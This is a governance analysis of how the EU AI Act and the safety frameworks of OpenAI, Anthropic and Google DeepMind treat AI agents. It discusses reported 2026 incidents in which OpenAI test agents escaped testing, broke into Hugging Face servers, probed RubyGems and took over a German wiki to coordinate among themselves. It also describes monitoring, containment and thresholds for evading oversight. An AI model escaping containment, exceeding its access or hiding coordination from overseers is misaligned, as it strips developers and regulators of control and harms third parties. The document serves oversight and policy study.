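Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation". The Act's duties generally apply once a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU, as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service, which applies only to systems, means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

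An escaped test agent doesn't fit either definition well. OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face or intend the agent to work there. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Scannell thinks the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that its drafters did not foresee agents escaping from tests.

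The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. The accidental escape that put an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was not a trial of this kind, although one could argue that the agent was in real world conditions.

A second limit, which may matter more, is that the exemption ends once a model is on the market. A developer therefore cannot rely on the exemption when it runs a new cybersecurity test on a model it already sells in the EU. Euronews describes the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as not yet on the EU market. But if OpenAI was already offering Sol there in July, the exemption would not cover Sol.

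### The argument that development is covered

The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". The Commission considers that lifecycle to run from the start of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, until the model is retired.

The Act's text supports this position well. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. If a model will cross the computation threshold, its provider may also have to notify the Commission months before release. These rules would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before a sale.

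These rules are hard to reconcile with the exemption for testing. One way to do so is to start from the Act's definition of a provider as a company that both develops a model and places it on the market. Suppose a model under test in June breaks into a Dutch retailer's computers, and its developer starts selling it in the EU in September. On this reading, the AI Office could ask from September whether the developer had properly assessed the risk of an escape. If the developer scrapped the model instead, the AI Office would have no case, because the model was never placed on the market.

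This reading gives both provisions some effect, but it doesn't fit the notification duty very well, since that duty can arise before anything is on sale. Oddly, it would also mean that the rules don't cover a model its developer considers too dangerous to sell.

An anonymous Commission official quoted by Euronews took a narrower position than the Commission's formal one. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, as an example. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

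This test is hard to find in the Act. An impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but it does not make a company a provider. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the lifecycle argument. If the duties begin with pre-training, a developer that takes no precautions is in breach before anything escapes, just as a laboratory can break containment rules without releasing a virus. The official may only have meant that the AI Office would choose to wait for an escape before acting.

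### Powers over a model that is not on sale

Even if the Act's duties apply during development, some of its remedies may not. Since August the AI Office has been able to ask a provider to limit EU access to a model, stop offering it or recall it, but a company can't recall a model it has never supplied. Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, and that using those powers before release "raises complex interpretive questions".

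Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was a lead negotiator on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That wording lends the critics some support, at least on recalls, though the other powers he listed would be more useful before release. Benifei wants clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", backed by enforcement and fines, but not a ban on research.

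The most relevant power for an unreleased model is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for enforcing the rules on GPAI models. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. That finding depends on whether the Act applied during testing, which the regulation cannot settle because it cannot extend the law it implements.

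The regulation also lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Inspectors with this access could probably learn a good deal about how a developer isolates its tests.

Keeping a model off the market would not stop its developer from testing it, and the incidents happened during tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares that a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and is using a different one.

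Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to clarify what they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer solves the safety problems. That would deal with the danger more directly than a sales ban. The Code is less useful against Meta, which has not signed it.

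Gori points to a similar problem in the EU's Product Liability Directive, on compensation for defective products. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the company's will. With AI, he says, authorities must decide whether it is enough that the company did not want the accident, or whether they should examine what it did to prevent one. Article 55 of the AI Act favours the second approach, because it requires providers to assess and reduce risks.

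### Which incidents developers must report

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but it filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents targeted in May. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems case public in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, they said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

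It is uncertain whether the Act required a report on RubyGems, though Soares writes that it did. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, and infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If OpenAI's account is correct, none of these seems to have happened at RubyGems.

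OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, leaving roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to communicate with each other. OpenAI acknowledged this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't clearly fit either category. Yet a regulator may learn more about loss of control from agents coordinating for weeks without their developer's approval than from many ordinary break-ins.

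Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has said that OpenAI did, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI filed its report late.

The company handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, using an established procedure, and the wiki episode as misalignment. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". Under the Act, the provider is the first to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, so a narrow interpretation can keep the AI Office from learning about it.

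*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Whether they are reportable also matters outside Europe because, according to Fortune (2026), no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was already in talks with the two companies. Since the Commission's powers began on 2 August, its officials have been able to demand technical records, examine models, question company staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). They can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office still intended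 to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The Office has few people for this work. Before the powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Benifei argues that the Office needs more resources, expertise and political backing to act immediately.

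In August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office is therefore already asking about containment, even though the limits of its authority over testing are unsettled.

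Virkkunen was speaking to the Act's scientific panel at a special meeting that the European Commission had convened on loss-of-control incidents and related technical developments. According to Euronews, the experts warned that leading developers have inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents may go unreported. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has written that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

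OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's breaches. The Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail and asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. The answer could matter greatly if the Commission relies on the anonymous official's argument about effects on the EU market.

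The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December, although Euronews described these inquiries as investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' answers.

Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. A case on that basis would test the lifecycle argument directly. Timing would also be a problem, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July, when providers already had duties under Article 55 but the Commission could not yet fine them. OpenAI could object to a fine for anything it did before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses in risk assessment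 continued after that date.

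## How developers' safety thresholds take agents into account

Developers' safety policies can apply to a model well before it goes on sale, so the dispute about testing mostly doesn't affect them. But these policies set thresholds for models' dangerous abilities, and they cover agents indirectly. Some thresholds concern a model's ability to work alone, and developers test models with the kind of tools and scaffolding an agent would have.

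### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A developer identifies a severe harm and the ways a model could contribute to it. The developer then sets a threshold at the level of ability where the danger becomes serious, tests its models against that threshold, and adds safeguards to any model that reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

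On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this finding and the Hugging Face break-in led the company to pause reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

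The threshold clearly had serious consequences, but the 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards a Critical model needs. It only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore had to decide which safeguards would be sufficient when it already had the model, and it released Astra less than four weeks after concluding that the model might be Critical.

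Anthropic has loosened the link between its thresholds and its safeguards. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has thresholds, but most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises specific protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

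### Whether a policy covers a model or an agent

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions "frontier AI models or systems" when it describes its thresholds, but its procedures apply to models. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. It reassesses a later version if the version's abilities have improved enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk. The framework does not list giving an unchanged model new tools as a reason to reassess it, although the company monitors models after release.

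OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering agents by name. It applies to "any agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the earlier safety assessment no longer fits. If OpenAI gave an older model control of a user's computer, it might have to assess the model again. A customer who did the same would probably not trigger a new assessment, since the provisions concern OpenAI's own deployments.

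Developers have a legal reason to keep measuring models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether "a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU's Code of Practice also requires tiers based on model capabilities. A developer could add thresholds for agents but would still need the ones for models.

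### Autonomy and self-replication

The table compares the current policies on the subjects most relevant to agents. OpenAI's policy is the April 2025 version, which the company still cited in September 2026.

| Subject | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Threshold for systems with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation" | Subject for research: carrying out a "long-horizon sequence of actions" without human direction | Lower-tier threshold for "situational awareness" and "stealth" |
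| Self-replication | No threshold | Subject for research: the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown" | No threshold, but security measures against a model "exfiltrating itself" |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers, or "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | "fully automated AI R&D" | Able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google |
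| Testing with tools | No specific rule | "best presently-available scaffolds" | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" |

All three companies once gave autonomy or self-replication more prominence in their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate itself and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that the levels of these abilities it had first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. The current policy has no threshold for replication.

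OpenAI tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category until April 2025, when it split the category in three and kept tracking only self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but sets no thresholds for. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI considered its accounts of how the two abilities could cause severe harm "not yet sufficiently mature".

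That was a reasonable position in April 2025, since a threshold is of little use if no one can tell when a model has reached it. It looks weaker after the Hugging Face break-in and the takeover of the German wiki. Even in 2025, OpenAI said it might require a report on safeguards against misalignment for models that have long-range autonomy and also reach High or Critical in a tracked category.

OpenAI's other thresholds also include autonomy where it makes a particular catastrophe more likely. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". The equivalent biological threshold includes a model that can run laboratory equipment by itself to produce a dangerous biological agent. OpenAI rated Astra on what it could do "with the right tools and access", which is close to a description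 of an AI agent.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian law and the EU's Code, goes further than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document has three tiers for loss of control, based on a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential to take unauthorised action. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. One example is acquiring resources despite active countermeasures, which resembles the self-replication category.

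The difference probably exists because the Code's signatories must assess loss of control. But OpenAI describes these tiers, apart from the parts on self-improvement, as "exploratory". The document also counts harm as severe if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

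Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, treated autonomy as a separate risk area, according to the summary of Google DeepMind (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The February 2025 version instead covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. In April 2026 the company combined misalignment with automated AI research and added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

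A model reaches the lower-tier threshold for misalignment when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This differs from autonomy, so a model that needs frequent instructions but is good at hiding what it does might reach the threshold even when an agent that works alone for a week in full view of its overseers does not. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new tier but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

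Anthropic's policy sets "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned systems fits agents best because it depends partly on how people use a model. A system reaches this threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access, so the same model could be above the threshold in one organisation and below it in another. The system must also be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. It may later apply to systems in government.

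### Automated AI research

An AI that does research has to plan experiments, write code, run it and respond to the results, so thresholds for automated AI research are in effect thresholds for agents. All three companies have them because faster research could lead to all other dangerous abilities sooner.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of a field that normally improves ninefold in a year. At double the speed, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

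In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady AI progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Agents could therefore do a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as their contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasons that steady progress might just continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

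A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At this level, OpenAI requires only stronger security. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman "research-scientist agent", or if it enables OpenAI to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to sustain that pace for several months.

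*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the Critical level, argues that the test of a fivefold speed-up would come too late, because OpenAI would have made about three years' worth of progress by the time it had sustained that speed for several months. It also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of models, and contrasts the fivefold speed-up with Anthropic's twofold one.

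The point about timing is fair, but it applies only to the second test. OpenAI intends the first, the superhuman research agent, as an early warning. That test is also vague, because the framework doesn't explain how to recognise such an agent. The critique proposes that development should halt when a model's "time horizon", as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. This measure would assess an agent's work directly, but tests made up of two-month tasks would be slow and expensive to build.

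Google DeepMind has one threshold for research agents that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for agents that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost. It does not quantify the acceleration. Besides testing models, it may judge whether these thresholds have been reached partly from its own experience of using AI in research, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating that work.

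The company also expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It cites this as a reason against the most costly security at the lower of the two thresholds, because a thief who stole only the model would get less of the benefit. Although its policy is built around models, the company is thus conceding that some dangerous abilities belong largely to the system.

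### Testing with tools and scaffolding

A threshold based on models can still take account of agents if the developer tests the model as part of an agent. To estimate how much ability a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. In its biological tests, for instance, it checks whether a model can answer questions about materials and whether it can use tools to order them over the internet.

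Google DeepMind seeks to test its model with enough scaffolding and computing power to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". The two approaches would often lead to the same test, but an attacker's scaffolding might be quite different from an ordinary business's.

Neither company treats one round of tests as final. OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding keeps improving, and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a higher-tier threshold.

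Anthropic's first policy set specific rules for testing, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from attackers, reasoning that particular methods can quickly become outdated. The current policy requires Risk Reports to describe the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour. It doesn't mention scaffolding or commit Anthropic to testing its models with realistic tools, though the company may well do so.

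A developer can run such tests before any customer has built an agent. But a test in which a model uses a terminal to break into a server does not show how often an agent with access to a company's payroll would make a mistake.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers differ mainly in which abilities they include. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Microsoft counts automated AI research as part of advanced autonomy and sorts abilities into four levels of risk from low to critical. Amazon covers automated research but does not list autonomy more generally.

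Meta sets its thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios, so an agent's independence matters only if it helps cause one of those scenarios. xAI's policy does include loss of control, and it relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. METR does not list it among the seven policies that aim to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, so a low score could reflect a poor test setup rather than limited ability.

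METR's survey lists self-replication as a separate threat for only one of the twelve developers, Magic, which develops coding models. NVIDIA bases its risk categories on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, which would suit agents better than capабilities alone.

### A weak model with broad permissions

Suppose a hospital group builds an agent on a model that is below every capability threshold in the three main policies. The agent can change prescriptions and infusion pump settings at forty hospitals without human approval. The model has no unusual skill in hacking or biology, but one misread instruction could harm many patients.

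Google DeepMind would deem the model's risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI's framework would not require any safeguards either, because broad permissions do not count against a weak model. Permissions matter in that framework only as a way to make a dangerous model safer. OpenAI can argue that a capable model cannot cause harm because the system around it restricts what it can do.

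Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems considers access. The hospital agent would still be unlikely to reach it, because even terrible harm to patients would not necessarily make a global catastrophe more likely.

Developers have a good reply to this argument. The harms in their policies are so large that few agents could cause them without an unusually capable model, no matter how broad the agents' permissions. Agents inherit a model's dangerous abilities, so it also makes sense to look for these once, before release, while the developer still controls the model. The developer cannot inspect the permissions that thousands of customers give their agents. Permissions are also a weak restraint on a model that can hack around them, as OpenAI found in July.

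This reply is convincing for biological weapons, where the main barrier is expertise, but less so where the main barrier is access. Google DeepMind defines its higher-tier thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes. If the hospitals have already given an agent control of the pumps, the agent needs little additional capability to do damage, so this method will not produce a useful threshold.

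OpenAI deliberately excludes cases such as an agent setting hospital pumps wrongly. It tracks a risk only if the risk is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused the same harm with the tools available in 2021. Ordinary software with the same access could also have set the pumps wrongly. Leaving that danger to medical-device law and the hospitals is defensible, but it means that a model below every threshold may still be unsafe for some jobs.

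The reply fits the Hugging Face break-in less well. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time of the break-in, so the models involved were below the level at which its framework generally requires safeguards throughout development. The harm was far too small to count as severe under the framework. Still, OpenAI responded by suspending runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, whether or not a model had reached a new threshold. In August it promised to revise the framework to better reflect future models' capabilities and "the environments in which they operate". The company evidently no longer thinks capability thresholds are enough by themselves.

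### Many agents at once

Suppose that factories use agents to buy electricity and power stations use agents to sell it. The agents run on models from five developers, and every model is below every safety threshold. Each agent reacts sensibly to the others' bids, but together they drive prices so high that factories have to close, even though none of the agents has shown a dangerous ability.

The policies can deal with groups of agents to some extent when one company runs them all. OpenAI's best available scaffolding could include many copies of a model sharing a task. The thresholds for automated research depend on total output, so they apply however many agents do the work. OpenAI also studies whether models might collude with the models meant to oversee them.

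None of this covers the electricity market, where the agents come from different companies. The policies use competitors' models mainly as a standard of comparison. Google DeepMind may decide that a release adds little risk if an equally capable model with weaker protections is already public. OpenAI may, under certain conditions, relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Both provisions concern how much risk one more model adds, not how the models might affect each other.

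As under the Code, testing each model separately could miss failures that arise when agents interact, so the argument for measuring capability is weaker here than in the hospital case. But it is not obvious what a developer should do instead, because it cannot test its model with competitors' unreleased ones or predict which agents its customers' agents will meet. Such failures may also rarely be large enough to count as severe. A developer could at least test its models alongside agents that other companies have released, but none of the three policies requires this.

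## What the policies say about agents in use

Frontier safety policies contain almost no rules about what a customer's agent may do. Developers have made more detailed promises about the agents they run themselves, which write code and carry out experiments before a model goes on sale. Since August 2026, OpenAI has made some of the most specific promises, mainly in blog posts, but it does not appear to have written them into a policy yet.

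### Which promises are binding

California's Senate Bill 53 makes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework binding. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework covers some practices that go beyond legal requirements, so breaking a promise in that document would not necessarily break the law.

Other documents commit a company to less. Samadi explains in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026) that a system card describes the tests and safeguards for one model at its release, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several models and the company's overall position. Both are useful evidence of what a company has done, but they don't determine what it will do with its next model. Even if a blog post announces a rule that is already in force, the company can later drop it without amending any policy. Senate Bill 53 does prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic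 risk.

### Permissions and human approval

The main policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no general rules on permissions for customers' agents, so the hospital group can't use them to find out which prescriptions its agent may change without a doctor's approval. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the word "agent" only for biological agents. It requires safeguards suited to a model's abilities and deployment, but does not list actions that need a person's approval.

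The framework takes some account of changes in use, because it repeats the Code's duty to update a model's safety report. One of OpenAI's examples of when an update is due is a model whose "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This might apply if OpenAI added the model to a product that makes payments, but probably not if the hospital group connected it to infusion pumps, since the pumps are not OpenAI's system.

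It makes sense for the customer to decide most permissions. The hospital group knows which mistakes would hurt patients, and a rule that suited its agent would make no sense for an agent that handles kettle refunds. But the customer knows much less than the developer about how the model tends to go wrong. A developer could reasonably promise in its policy that its own agent products will ask before doing anything irreversible unless the customer turns this off. Developers can already build in this default, but without the promise, a product team can remove it as easily as any other setting.

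OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that the best protection against harmful manipulation may be measures such as monitoring after a model's release, rather than tests beforehand. The same reasoning applies to agents' permissions.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

An agent that works for its own developer may have access to the company's source code and computing clusters before outsiders know that its model exists. The developer is both the agent's maker and its user, so it can't treat permissions as a customer's responsibility. The three companies' policies each cover a different part of internal use.

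OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has covered important agents used only by staff since April 2025, and its safeguards for Critical models apply even to models OpenAI has no plans to release. The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That wording resembles Senate Bill 53, which requires developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from a model circumventing oversight. The newer framework could therefore cover an internal agent that hides its actions from its monitors, but probably not one that openly deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction.

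Google DeepMind extended its policy to some internal use in September 2025. It had previously reviewed a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds. It promised the same review for large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research.

Anthropic addresses internal use mainly through its Risk Reports. According to Samadi, version 3.1 of its policy requires these reports to cover all public models and certain internal ones. The requirement probably dates from version 3.0, which introduced the reports, because Anthropic describes the changes in 3.1 as minor. The table is based on Anthropic's own record of its policy revisions.

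| Version | In effect from | Main changes relevant to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports and published roadmaps of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
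| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Refines how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the required internal readership of unredacted reports and lets each report use a cut-off date |

These changes concern how Anthropic examines its risks and who checks the result. They do not limit the access of the company's coding agents in advance, though a Risk Report might conclude that the agents have too much.

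The July revision also loosened some of the checks. Anthropic must now share the full report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Several outside reviewers may now divide the full text between them, as long as every part is evaluated by at least one of them. There are good reasons to limit who sees sensitive security details, but an agent's risk can depend on a combination of facts in different chapters, and it is now possible that no single outsider will read them all. However, the public version must now indicate where Anthropic has removed material.

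The cut-off date involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models and actions only up to 15 July. Anthropic introduced the cut-off to avoid rushed analysis of recent changes. If the company gave an internal agent new permissions on 20 July, readers might not learn about them until a later report.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

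Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored some internal agents, mainly in staff use of its leading models and in its most advanced reinforcement learning. It did not monitor every training run that used tools. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

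On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. The new system first checks the model's internal activity for signs of trouble, then passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

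OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a sensible rule because staff do not have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they interrupt an expensive training run.

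OpenAI's safety monitoring adds an average of roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing that models use to produce output, though the amount varies widely between jobs. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company will not bill customers for the cost. Still, a competitor that skipped this monitoring could do more training with the same chips, which is a reason to want the requirement in law or in a shared standard.

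The August rule suits agents better than a capability threshold because it depends on tools as well as ability. It does not require monitoring for a Sol-level model that only answers test questions, but it does once that model can run code. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in all internal uses involving tools, and in most other uses inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

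### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from training to release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
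|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Training to behave as intended, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

In effect, the stages set how much access a model has. During research, a model has little access because OpenAI does not yet trust its behaviour. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and before allowing it, tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. The tests include replaying records of past work by Codex, the company's coding agent.

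OpenAI gives several reasons for stricter controls during research. Models at that stage have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Researchers also sometimes use far larger groups of agents than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI had work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

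OpenAI also generally requires staff who use Codex to use Auto-Review, a feature that assesses actions that may be risky and refers them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞. The hospital group might want something similar for changes to prescriptions. But OpenAI describes the requirement as one for its own employees, and it appears in an account of company practice, not in the Frontier Governance Framework.

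The next table shows how much of OpenAI's detail is outside the framework that Californian law requires it to follow.

| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | OpenAI's posts, August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Models run in isolation, with restricted outgoing connections by default | Access widens at each stage, after a safety review |
| Human approval | No rule for agents' actions | Auto-Review for staff who use Codex |
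| Monitoring | Automated detection, human review and investigations after release | Monitoring of all internal use with tools |
| Stopping | Response teams contain incidents when necessary | Research models stop within 35 seconds of a decision |
| Reporting | Reports to authorities when the law requires them | Any employee can propose an incident for publication |

The framework lists isolation among its security measures against insider threats, beside staff screening and training, so the entry is less directly about agents than it looks. Isolation could still restrain an agent.

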